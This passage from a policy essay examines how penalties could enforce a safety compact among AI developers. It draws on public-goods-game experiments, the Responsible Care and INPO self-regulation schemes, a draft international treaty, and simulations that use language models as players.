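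A larger experiment at the same university gives more reason for doubt. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had 276 students vote on a ready-made fine, and 53 percent supported it. Students' ratings of their own political philosophy, from very liberal to very conservative, did not predict their votes. But students were more likely to support the fine if they had cooperated more before the vote, or if their partners had cooperated little. Support was also higher among students with better mathematics scores and those who did well in a guessing game that rewards anticipating how others think. Dal Bó's review of such experiments likewise reports new results suggesting that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand the situation.

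Support for penalties was linked to cooperation in both experiments, but to political views only in the smaller one. However, the two experiments used different votes. The 276 students could only accept or reject a fine, so a conservative who preferred a mild fine to a heavy one could not show it.

Attitudes had little effect on contributions once an effective penalty was in force. In the groups without fines, students with more cooperative schedules or higher test scores contributed more at first and then cut back faster. But when the penalty was at least 0.7 for each unit held back, neither cooperative attitude, political views nor test scores significantly predicted contributions. Cooperative attitude still had some effect when Putterman and his colleagues analyzed the exact size of the penalty instead of whether it reached 0.7. A compact with a deterrent penalty can thus work even if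 some members are selfish. Members' attitudes matter more when they decide whether to adopt the penalty, or if it turns out to be too weak.

### Punishing the people who contribute most

About one in ten individual votes at Brown were for penalizing contributions instead of free-riding. These votes rarely had any effect because the majority overruled them. With peer sanctions, however, a single player can punish a generous player without anyone else's consent.

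Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied punishment among 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Herrmann and his colleagues called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

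Students punished free-riders about as much everywhere, but antisocial punishment varied greatly. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. This affected how many of their 20 tokens students contributed on average.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
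| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Melbourne contributed less than those in Athens without punishment, but more than twice as much with it. The power to punish made no significant difference to contributions in five of the 16 cities.

Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. In most of the cities, students who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also mention resentment of do-gooders and a desire to get ahead of others. Punishment is an effective way to get ahead when it costs the target three times as much as the punisher.

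Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low levels of it to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China does not fit this pattern. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to tell which of the many differences between countries explains the results. The figures for Chengdu and Seoul cannot be used to predict how Chinese or Korean AI developers would treat one another.

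Among AI developers, the desire to get ahead is the most plausible of these motives. If one company's strict tests made its competitors look careless, they might stop sharing threat information with it on some pretext. A jointly chosen rule can prevent this by specifying which conduct members may punish. In an earlier experiment where identical players voted on whom they could punish, no group allowed the punishment of high contributors in any of 160 votes, although low contributors were more likely than others to vote for it. This protection did fail in Group 13 at Brown, but only after three fines that were too weak.

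### Whether people obey a rule better if they chose it

A group that votes for a fine may then cooperate for reasons other than having chosen it democratically. The fine may work just as well when someone else imposes it, or the group may contain cooperative people who would have contributed anyway. Members may also learn something about one another from the vote. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, separates these three influences from the effect of democratic choice itself.

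Tyran and Feld (2002) compared chosen and imposed fines in groups of three in *Why People Obey the Law*. Each student had 20 points, and every point contributed to the pot returned 0.5 points to each member. Anyone who contributed less than 20 paid a flat fine, which had to exceed 10 points to deter a self-interested player. The severe fine was 14 points and the mild one was 4, so a student who kept everything and paid the mild fine still earned 6 points more than by contributing everything. The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 students and let another 60 vote on them. The table shows contributions as a share of the maximum.

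| Rule | Imposed | Chosen by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mild fine | 38% | 64% |
| Severe fine | 93% | 96% |

Students contributed 30 percent when the experimenters imposed no fine, so the imposed mild fine had very little effect. The journal version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), also concludes that a mild fine works much better when a group chooses it.

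To check whether cooperative voters explained the result, Tyran and Feld looked at supporters and opponents separately. Supporters of the mild fine contributed 62 percent when it passed but only 17 percent when it failed. Opponents contributed 68 percent when it passed and 23 percent when it failed. If supporters had been more cooperative, they would have contributed more than opponents, and the outcome of the vote would have affected their contributions less.

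Tyran and Feld think that the students saw a vote for the fine as a promise to cooperate. On average, a student expected the other two to contribute about 25 percent if neither of them had voted for the fine and about 95 percent if both had. Students who expected more from the others contributed more themselves, as conditional cooperators do.

But a failed vote also signals low support, and groups that rejected the mild fine contributed just 22 percent. Since 60 percent of the students were in groups that accepted it, the average over both outcomes was about 47 percent, not far above the 38 percent under the imposed fine. Members of a compact who propose a weak penalty take a similar risk, because if the proposal fails, everyone learns how little support it had.

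Tyran and Feld's check also can't separate the effect of the fine from the effect of knowing that a majority wanted it, since both were present when the vote passed and absent when it failed. Dal Bó and colleagues solved this problem by sometimes ignoring the vote. Their students played in pairs, and each player chose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators received 50 points each and two defectors 40 each. If only one cooperated, the defector received 60 and the cooperator 10. The proposed fine reduced the lone defector's 60 points to 48.

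After ten rounds, groups of four students voted on the fine. A computer then randomly either counted the votes or overrode them and made the choice itself, and it told the students which. Two students who had voted the same way could therefore face the same fine, one because the group had chosen it and the other because the computer had. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round.

| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
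|---|---|---|
| Fine, student voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Fine, student voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| No fine, student voted for one | 24% | 24% |
| No fine, student voted against one | 15% | 4% |

Supporters cooperated much more under a fine that their group had chosen. Who chose the fine made no difference to opponents at first. A few rounds later, they also cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they met more cooperative partners, but this effect then disappeared. The results for opponents are imprecise because only 17 of them were in groups that chose the fine.

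Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and his colleagues attribute 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences in who voted for it.

This fine was weak. Even with it, a student did better by cooperating only if the partner was more than 94 percent likely to cooperate. A vote could help by making cooperation the obvious thing to expect. However, Dal Bó and his colleagues argue that what students learned about one another from the vote does not explain the effect. This is hard to reconcile with Tyran and Feld's account.

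Choosing a rule doesn't always help either. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, confirms the benefit in the 2010 data using a different statistical method, but finds no benefit in an experiment where participants did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. In a similar comparison in China, participants cooperated most under a rule that the experimenters imposed.

For an AI compact, the most useful result may be that the severe fine worked almost as well when it was imposed as when students chose it. If a penalty is large enough to deter a breach, members will comply whoever wrote it. Their consent matters more when the penalty is too small, as it would be in the imaginary race for $1 trillion, where no company could pay a large enough fine. But consent is unlikely to make up for so large a shortfall. A student who obeyed the mild fine when the others contributed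 everything gave up 6 points, worth about $2.70, while a company in that race would give up a chance of winning worth $300 billion.

### From students to companies

The players in these experiments acted as individuals, anonymously and for small sums. Even among individuals, students are not always a good guide to how professionals behave. In *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas*, Dickinson, Masclet and Villeval (2014) found that newly appointed police commissioners cooperated significantly more than students in two games. When the experimenters imposed a system of sanctions, the commissioners also bore more of the cost of punishing others. People who choose police work may care more than most about rules. People who found or run AI companies may also differ from students, but this experiment doesn't show in which direction.

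Several people would also decide a company's vote in a compact. The chief executive would probably negotiate the penalty and the board would approve it, so the outcome depends on who chooses the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so his attitude could matter a great deal. Anthropic designed a trust to elect most of its directors, and the trust's members own no shares in the company. Nvidia's shareholders have one vote per share, so large investment funds have more influence there.

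Discussion within a board may weaken the influence of personal attitudes. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, a 2012 survey of experiments, Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter concluded that groups generally follow the predictions of the theory of self-interest more closely than individuals do. Pressure from shareholders also tends to weaken the influence of personal attitudes.

A company's investors may favour a penalty even when its management doesn't. When one of the five developers in the game free-rides, it gains 14 units and the other four lose 24 in total. A fund that owns 1 percent of all five loses overall, so it should favour a penalty. But a fund that owns 10 percent of the free-rider and 1 percent of each of the others gains 1.4 units and loses 0.24. A fund profits from the breach whenever its share in the free-rider is more than about 1.7 times its share in each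 of the others. Large index funds own several of the listed signatories, and Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic, so some owners may have more reason to want a penalty than any single company has.

A company could still have something like a cooperative attitude. It might offer to delay a model by four weeks if two rivals did the same, and by eight weeks if all of them did. This would resemble a conditional cooperator's schedule, but the motive could be purely strategic, since a company loses less by delaying when its rivals delay too. The students could also lose money because of their answers, with no later benefit. A company's schedule would be informative only if it were binding, because the company may otherwise gain good publicity from a conditional promise that it never expects to have to keep.

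The left-right results are even less useful for predicting a company's position. They describe small differences among students who all had the same financial interest in a penalty, whereas developers' interests differ. The leader in the race for $1 trillion would oppose a limit that evened the odds, whatever its chief executive's politics. A company also has no political score of its own, and averaging its directors' scores would ignore who controls the board. With only six signatories, no one could reliably separate the influence of politics from that of size, market position or business model.

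Citizens have no vote in the compact, but public opinion can push politicians to act. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans agreed. The question was about rules in general, though, not penalties. People who support a safety rule may disagree about whether a company that breaks it should pay a token fine or lose the right to train its next model.

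## Who imposes the penalty

In the game with five developers, the bank collects every fine automatically, but real AI developers would need someone to carry out the penalties they agreed on. They could do it themselves, for instance by refusing to share threat information with an offender. They could also fund a common body to do it or leave it to a government.

| | Fellow members | A body the members fund | A government |
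|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Whichever members punish | All members, through fees | Mostly taxpayers |
| When they pay | Only after a breach | All the time | All the time |
| How an offender may resist | Retaliate | Leave the compact or stop paying | Sue, lobby or move abroad |

### Why members leave punishment to one another

Punishment by fellow members uses no resources while everyone complies. Its weakness is that each member is tempted to let others do the punishing, which is called second-order free-riding. Suppose one of the five developers has contributed nothing, and each of the other four can give up 2 units to take 6 from it. A loyal member that punishes ends with 22 units instead of 24, whatever the other three do.

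In the last round, then, a self-interested member doesn't punish. The free-rider can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter it. In the second-to-last round, everyone knows that the last round will go badly whether or not they punish now, so punishing again has no future benefit. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) conclude in *Self-Organization for Collective Action* that the right to punish has no effect among purely self-interested players who know when the game ends and know that the others are self-interested too.

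A loyal member can gain by punishing if the game has no known end. Suppose a free-rider contributes in the next round if punishment has left it worse off than contributing would have. Three members must punish to have this effect, and the free-rider's contribution then raises each loyal member's next payoff from 24 to 30. The table shows what one loyal member gains or loses by punishing.

| How many of the other three punish | Effect of also punishing | Net gain |
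|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, too few punishers | −2 |
| 1 | None, too few punishers | −2 |
| 2 | The free-rider starts contributing | +4 |
| 3 | None, the others were enough | −2 |

A member gains from punishing only if exactly two of the other three also punish. If each of them does so independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). That chance must be at least one in three to justify spending 2 units for a possible 6, so *p* must lie between about 45 and 84 percent. Below that range, a member expects its effort to be wasted. Above it, the member can leave punishment to the others and save its 2 units, so members who punish very reliably give each other a reason to stop.

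The members could also punish anyone who fails to punish. But that is a burden too, so each member would again prefer to leave it to the others.

Even members that are willing to punish may do it badly. Markussen and his colleagues quote John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that when people judge their own cases, "passion and revenge is very apt to carry them too far", and that offenders who resist make punishment dangerous. He thought people give the power to punish to a government for these reasons.

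### Paying before anyone breaks the rule

A funded body avoids second-order free-riding because the members decide about enforcement together, before there is an offender. Suppose they vote on a fee of 3 units per round for a body that fines free-riders heavily enough to deter them. Under either result, the members are treated alike: either all five pay the fee or nobody does. If the proposal passes, everyone contributes and ends with 27 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. Nobody has to volunteer to punish a breach, because the body already has its money and instructions.

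The fee has to be compulsory, or members will free-ride on the fund instead. A missing payment is at least easy to detect, and the rule can treat it like any other breach. Markussen and his colleagues cite a seventh-century English law code under which anyone who failed to pay church dues by Martinmas owed sixty shillings plus twelve times the dues.

People will pay into a voluntary punishment fund to some extent. *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) describes a 1986 experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which each unit that players paid into such a fund took two units from the lowest contributor. Contributions to the public good rose. But Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski found in 2012 that most players chose a paid enforcer over punishing in person when the enforcer also penalized players who contributed to the public good but had not paid for the enforcer.

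The disadvantage of a funded body is that members pay for it even when nobody breaks the rule. With punishment by fellow members, a loyal developer in the example earns 30 in a round without breaches and 22 in a round with one free-rider and four punishers. With the body, it always earns 27. It is therefore better off with the body only if breaches would otherwise occur in more than three rounds out of eight. If they occurred in one round out of ten, it would average 29.2 without the body, which is 2.2 more than it earns with it.

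This comparison assumes that the four loyal members will punish. The theory predicts that they won't, so the choice between enforcers depends largely on how people behave in practice.

### Experiments on choosing an enforcer

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to join a community that allowed punishment in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). They divided 84 participants into seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, every participant joined one of two communities and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to its pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In one community, members could then spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Members of the other community could do neither.

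The temptation to free-ride was strong. If all 12 people were in the same community, a participant got back only 0.13 tokens for each token they contributed, less than half the 0.3 in the game with five developers.

Only about a third of the participants chose the community with sanctions at first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that 92.9 percent were in it by the end and that contributions there averaged 18.3 tokens. The original experiment's abstract, which Giberson (2006) quoted on his economics blog, went slightly further and described the community without sanctions as "fully depopulated". When seven European laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants, most again moved to the community with sanctions, though the result was weaker in two laboratories.

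These participants could move at no cost, and their only alternative was a community without any sanctions. Markussen and his colleagues added a third option, a formal sanction with a fixed fee. At the University of Copenhagen in 2009, 260 students played in groups of five for 28 rounds. Each had 20 points per round, and every point in the pot returned 0.4 to each member. Holding back a point therefore gained a player 0.6, and a formal fine had to exceed that to deter a self-interested player. Some groups could adopt a fine of 0.8 per point held back, which was enough, and others a fine of 0.4, which was too weak. The fee was either 2 or 8 points per member per round. Under peer sanctions, a player could spend 1 point to take 4 from someone else.

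If everyone contributed, each player earned 40 points instead of 20, so the fee took either 10 or 40 percent of the gain. In theory, a group should accept the deterrent fine with either fee, because each player would still keep at least 32 points. After four rounds without sanctions, the groups voted six times, each time between two of the three options.

| Formal fine and fee | Groups choosing the fine over no sanctions, first vote on it | Groups choosing peer sanctions over none, first and second votes | Groups choosing the fine over peer sanctions, last vote |
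|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrent, fee of 2 | Over 70% | 21%, then 50% | 57% |
| Deterrent, fee of 8 | Under 20% | 25%, then 50% | About a third |
| Too weak, fee of 2 | Nearly 60% | 14%, then 64% | Under 40% |
| Too weak, fee of 8 | Under 10% | 25%, then 67% | None |

The fee mattered more than the theory predicts, and in the early votes it mattered more than whether the fine was a deterrent, because students cooperated a good deal without any fine. In the groups that could adopt the deterrent fine for a fee of 8 points, members playing without sanctions typically contributed more than 11 points on average. If everyone contributes 11, each player ends up with 31. With the fine they contributed about 19, which gives each player 39, or 31 after the fee, so adopting it gained them almost nothing.

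Peer sanctions became more popular as the students gained experience. In the second half of the experiment, peer sanctions raised earnings by more than they cost, whatever the alternative was. Formal fines did so only if they were both cheap and large enough to deter. The number of groups is small, however, and the 57 percent in the table is 8 of 14 groups.

Kamei and his colleagues let groups at Brown University set the formal fine themselves between 2009 and 2011, whereas the experimenters had set it in Copenhagen. The groups again had five members, 20 points each and a return of 0.4, and they played for 24 rounds. Every four rounds they voted between peer and formal sanctions, some of them only after trying both. A group that chose formal sanctions then voted in every round on whether to penalize keeping money or contributing it, and on whether the fine for each point would be 0, 0.4,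 0.8 or 1.2. Some groups paid no fee for formal sanctions, while in others each member paid 5 points per round.

Groups chose formal sanctions in 75 of 87 votes (86 percent) when there was no fee and in 27 of 96 (28 percent) when there was one.

The students' earnings help explain this. In groups that used peer sanctions in more than one phase, members earned 31.1 points per round in the first of those phases and 36.6 in the last. If everyone complied under a formal fine, they would earn 40 points per round without a fee and 35 with it. So for experienced groups, the fee is worth paying only if it is below about 3.4 points. If peer sanctions had no effect, as the theory predicts, any fee below 20 points would be worth paying. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to vote for whichever system turned out to pay better.

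The groups at Brown designed their formal sanctions well. In almost 98 percent of these votes they aimed the fine at money kept back, and about nine times in ten they then set it high enough to deter free-riding. But groups that were paying the fee chose the highest fine only 65 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without a fee. Kamei and his colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to add to what they were already paying. A compact could make the same mistake by funding an expensive inspectorate and then letting it impose only token fines.

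Peer sanctions did well in these experiments because many people punish even when it costs them money. Three-quarters of the Brown students who could punish did so at least once, and less than 8 percent of the punishment fell on members who had contributed more than their group's median. Punishment rose in the last round, when it could no longer influence anyone, so at least some of it was not meant to encourage future cooperation. But members could still free-ride by letting others pay to punish, and the students at Brown and in Copenhagen may be better at peer sanctions than most. Herrmann and colleagues found that the power to punish did not raise contributions in Athens and Muscat.

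Retaliation could also undermine peer sanctions, since AI developers would know who had cut them off. In a 2008 experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis, players learned who had punished them and could immediately strike back. They became less willing to punish free-riders, and contributions no longer rose. Kamei and his colleagues also ran sessions in which players could see who had punished whom, and peer sanctions worked at least as well as before. The two experiments gave players different opportunities to retaliate, so they don't settle the question.

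The experiments suggest that a compact should compare the cost of a funded body with what its members could achieve by punishing one another. If the Accord's six signatories would each gain $1 billion a year when all of them kept their commitments, and an enforcement body would cost $300 million a year, each signatory's $50 million share would be 5 percent of its gain. When the share was 10 percent, most of the Copenhagen groups eventually preferred a deterrent fine to peer sanctions, so on these invented figures the six companies should be willing to pay.

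The case for a funded body is probably stronger among AI developers than among students. The students saw every contribution exactly, and a point spent on punishment cost the target four. A company that stops exchanging threat information with a rival may lose about as much as the rival does, and it often can't be sure that the rival broke a promise. (Researchers have also compared punishment by peers and by institutions in formal models of an AI race.)

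### Two industries that policed themselves

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, months after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required members to follow principles and codes of practice on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. Like today's AI developers, the companies shared a reputation, and an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them.

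Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants have to report to the government. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because the programme improved their reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

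Companies that expected trouble may have joined for protection, which makes it hard to isolate the programme's effect. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in two 2013 articles. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxic emissions by about 16 percent but reduced accidents at their plants by more than two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its own workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI developers might keep a promise to protect their models from theft even without a penalty, but be more likely to break a promise to delay a profitable release.

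The American nuclear industry built a stronger system. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and funded it through their dues. INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years, and gives the plant a rating. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it discusses them at a meeting of all the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

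INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, but the mutual company that insures the plants requires operators to be members of INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require a plant to have property insurance, so an operator expelled from INPO could end up unable to run its plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, can also shut one down.

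*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, shows how much INPO depended on the commission. INPO had privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it made few changes. In 1987 the commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, which helped to push out its chairman and president soon afterwards.

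American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the following decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much.

AI developers have only some of what made INPO effective. An accident at one company could harm all of them, and the Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly, which could give them something like INPO's meetings of chief executives. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see at least as much as INPO's inspectors do. But no American agency licenses frontier models or can revoke a developer's permission to operate, and a developer doesn't need insurance from its competitors to train a model. AI developers also compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear operators were regional monopolies when INPO began and lost no customers by helping one another.

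The developers could create some leverage by contract. If cloud providers sold computing power for training only to companies in good standing with a common inspectorate, expulsion would have roughly the effect that losing insurance has on a nuclear operator. Banks and hospitals could also refuse to buy from a company without a satisfactory rating. Such arrangements would have less hold over a developer that owns its data centres than INPO has over nuclear operators, and a cloud provider that also develops models might be slow to cut itself off.

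### Enforcement by states

A government can punish companies that never joined a compact or that have left it, and it can force companies to hand over evidence. Some governments already have legal penalties for AI developers, but these apply only within each government's jurisdiction, so a worldwide limit would require governments to enforce rules on each other.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation. The treaty is meant to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans at every mental task until someone knows how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

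The draft measures training runs by the number of basic arithmetic operations they require. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that several existing models exceed the upper limit. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, since better methods could otherwise produce a dangerous model from a smaller run.

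The draft has two levels of enforcement. Each country would have an agency that penalizes researchers and organisations within its borders for banned research, and would change its laws where necessary. The penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter it. The draft article sets no amounts, but the accompanying notes say that penalties may need to be severe and cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for revealing nuclear secrets. The notes also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

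The members would put diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions on any state that broke the agreement or refused to join. If those failed, the members could take further steps to disrupt the state's project.

Second-order free-riding can return at this level. Economic sanctions also hurt exporters in the country that imposes them, so each government would prefer that others impose them. Giving the leading role to two large powers reduces the problem, because neither can assume that its contribution is unnecessary. But if one of them is the offender, the other would have to lead the punishment alone, against the country best able to retaliate.

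The draft also gives governments a great deal of power over research. Scher and colleagues admit that states could abuse the monitoring, but they think a private company in control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the agreement, and propose introducing it in stages. A compact among companies can start sooner, but it has no way to punish a developer that doesn't join.

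### Trying out penalty rules on language models

Experiments with human players are slow and expensive, so designers of a compact might test their penalty rule on simulated members instead. A language model can play each member, and a researcher can repeat the game hundreds of times with different fines and enforcers. The results are informative only if the models respond to penalties as people or companies would.

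Guzman Piedrahita and his colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment with language models in early 2025. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds, choosing in each round between a community with sanctions and one without. As in the original, members of the community with sanctions could spend tokens on punishments or rewards. The table compares some of the models with the human participants.

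| Players | Choices of the community with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 92.9% at the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini often explained its choice in the terms of free-riding theory. The o3-mini agents always chose sanctions at the medium setting but contributed only about half their tokens, so a preference for sanctions did not guarantee cooperation.

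Llama's agents resembled the humans in where they went and how much they gave, but they handed out many more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. Punishment still seems to have lowered the agents' earnings. With average contributions of 18.7 tokens, each agent should have earned about 51 per round before sanctions, but the reported average was 46.8. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment apparently destroyed the difference. GPT-4o's agents contributed less and hardly ever punished, yet they earned slightly more, 48.1 tokens.

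In a second experiment, reported in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested directly whether punishment makes simulated players contribute more. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available models, played the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students, again with and without punishment.

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. With language models of every size, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. For example, the largest model's average fell from 8.0 to 7.5, and a medium-sized model's fell from 15.6 to 13.6.

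Three of the six models tended to punish the players who had contributed most. This pattern looks like the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues observed. Agents that had been punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so revenge does not explain it. The largest model mostly punished low contributors instead. Teo also tried calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction", but this made no consistent difference.

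Teo's paper is a working draft by a single researcher, and he warns that the choice of targets varied with model size and wording. His software also counted some unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the results show. Both experiments used models well behind the best systems of late 2026. Guzman Piedrahita and his colleagues ran the game five times for most models and only once for o1-preview. Newer models might respond quite differently, but that would also be a reason for caution, because a verdict on a penalty rule should not depend on which model a researcher used.

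Teo's other results point to two more problems. Without a penalty, students contribute less from round to round, but his agents' contributions stayed level or rose. People also learn to choose better rules. Kamei and his colleagues let some groups vote from the start. Among those that fined members for money they kept, fewer than half chose the highest fine in the first phase, but all did in the last two. Agents that don't adjust to what happens in the game are unlikely to reproduce such learning. The second problem is that Teo's agents were too much alike. Contributions varied much less among copies of one model than among people, though mixing different models and settings closed most of the gap. A vote among near-identical agents would be weak evidence about a compact whose members have conflicting interests.

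Tests of a penalty rule done this way should therefore begin with cases where the human result is known. The simulated members should contribute less over time without a fine and more with a deterrent one, and they should choose formal sanctions less often as the fee rises. If they fail these tests, their response to a new rule is not evidence of how companies would respond. Passing would show only that they resemble students, who differ from companies in the ways already described.

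Language models can still help without having to behave like people. A drafter could give a model the text of a duty, such as the illustrative one on hacking tests, and ask for the easiest way to comply without becoming any safer. If the model finds a loophole, the drafter can check it against the text and close it.

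## Who joins when members can be punished

A penalty rule binds only the companies that accept it, unless a government imposes it. A developer can therefore avoid fines by keeping its promise, or by making no promise and leaving the safety work to the others.

### The advantage of staying outside

Suppose the penalty is heavy enough that every member of the compact contributes all 20 units, while outsiders contribute nothing. Each unit in the pot still gives each of the five developers 0.3, including the outsiders.

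| Number of members | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 | 18 | 38 |
| 4 | 24 | 44 |
| 5 | 30 | – |

When four developers have joined, the fifth ends with 44 if it stays outside and 30 if it joins, so it stays outside. The four would like it to join, but they still do better with their compact than without one. If only three had joined, they would do no better with a compact than without one, so they would dissolve it.

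A compact of four is therefore stable. A member that left would hope to end with 38, but the remaining three would give up. It would then end with 20, less than the 24 it had before.

The trouble is that each developer would rather be the outsider with 44 than a member with 24. Suppose all five decide at the same moment whether to sign, and the compact takes effect if at least four do. A developer gains 4 units by signing if exactly three others sign, and loses 14 if all four others sign. If each of the others signs with probability *p*, the two effects balance when

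4 × 4*p*³(1 − *p*) = 14 × *p*⁴,

which makes *p* about 53 percent. At least four developers then sign only 23 percent of the time.

### Making every signature decisive

A minimum participation rule makes an agreement take effect only once a stated number of parties has joined. If that number is five, no developer can get a payoff of 44 by refusing to sign, because the compact then fails and everyone gets 20. When the other four have signed, the fifth raises its payoff from 20 to 30 by signing too. If one of the others holds out, signing does not lower a developer's payoff, because the duties never take effect.

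This works only if the other four would abandon the compact. Once the fifth has refused, they can still get 24 each by lowering the required number to four. A developer that expects them to lower it will refuse to join and wait to receive 44.

A high threshold also lets a single party block the agreement or demand concessions for joining. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 and lists 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. Several never have, so the treaty is still not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed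 to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

Kyoto's second condition would suit AI developers better than a simple count, since ten small companies can't make up for the absence of a leading one. A compact might take effect once its signatories controlled, say, 90 percent of the computing power for frontier training. But no threshold set today can make a future competitor's signature decisive. If a sixth developer with the same payoffs entered after all five had joined, it would get 50 by staying out and 36 by joining.

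Members can also attract outsiders by offering a benefit that only members receive. In the example, the benefit would have to be worth more than 14 units to bring in the fifth developer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. AI developers could reserve threat information or access to shared testing facilities for members, although a leading company might not need either.

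### Groups that would not leave anyone outside

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied whether people form an organization with penalties when others can stay outside it. An organization with *m* members and a total running cost of *C* is worth having in the game with five developers if

0.3 × 20*m* − *C*/*m* > 20.

If enforcement is free, a compact needs at least four members to be worthwhile. Four members still gain if enforcement costs 15 units a round, ending with 20.25 units each. At 16 units they gain nothing, so only a compact of all five is worthwhile.

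The experiment, at the University of Amsterdam, used groups of four students who stayed together for 20 rounds. Each student had 20 points per round and first announced whether they were willing to join an organization whose members had to contribute all their points to a shared pot. The students then learned how many were willing, and the organization took effect only if all the willing students approved it. Its members split a cost of 2 points, while students outside it could contribute as much as they liked. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every student in some groups and 0.65 in others.

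In theory, players who cared only about their own earnings would tend to form the smallest worthwhile organization, and the rest would free-ride. The students rarely accepted this outcome.

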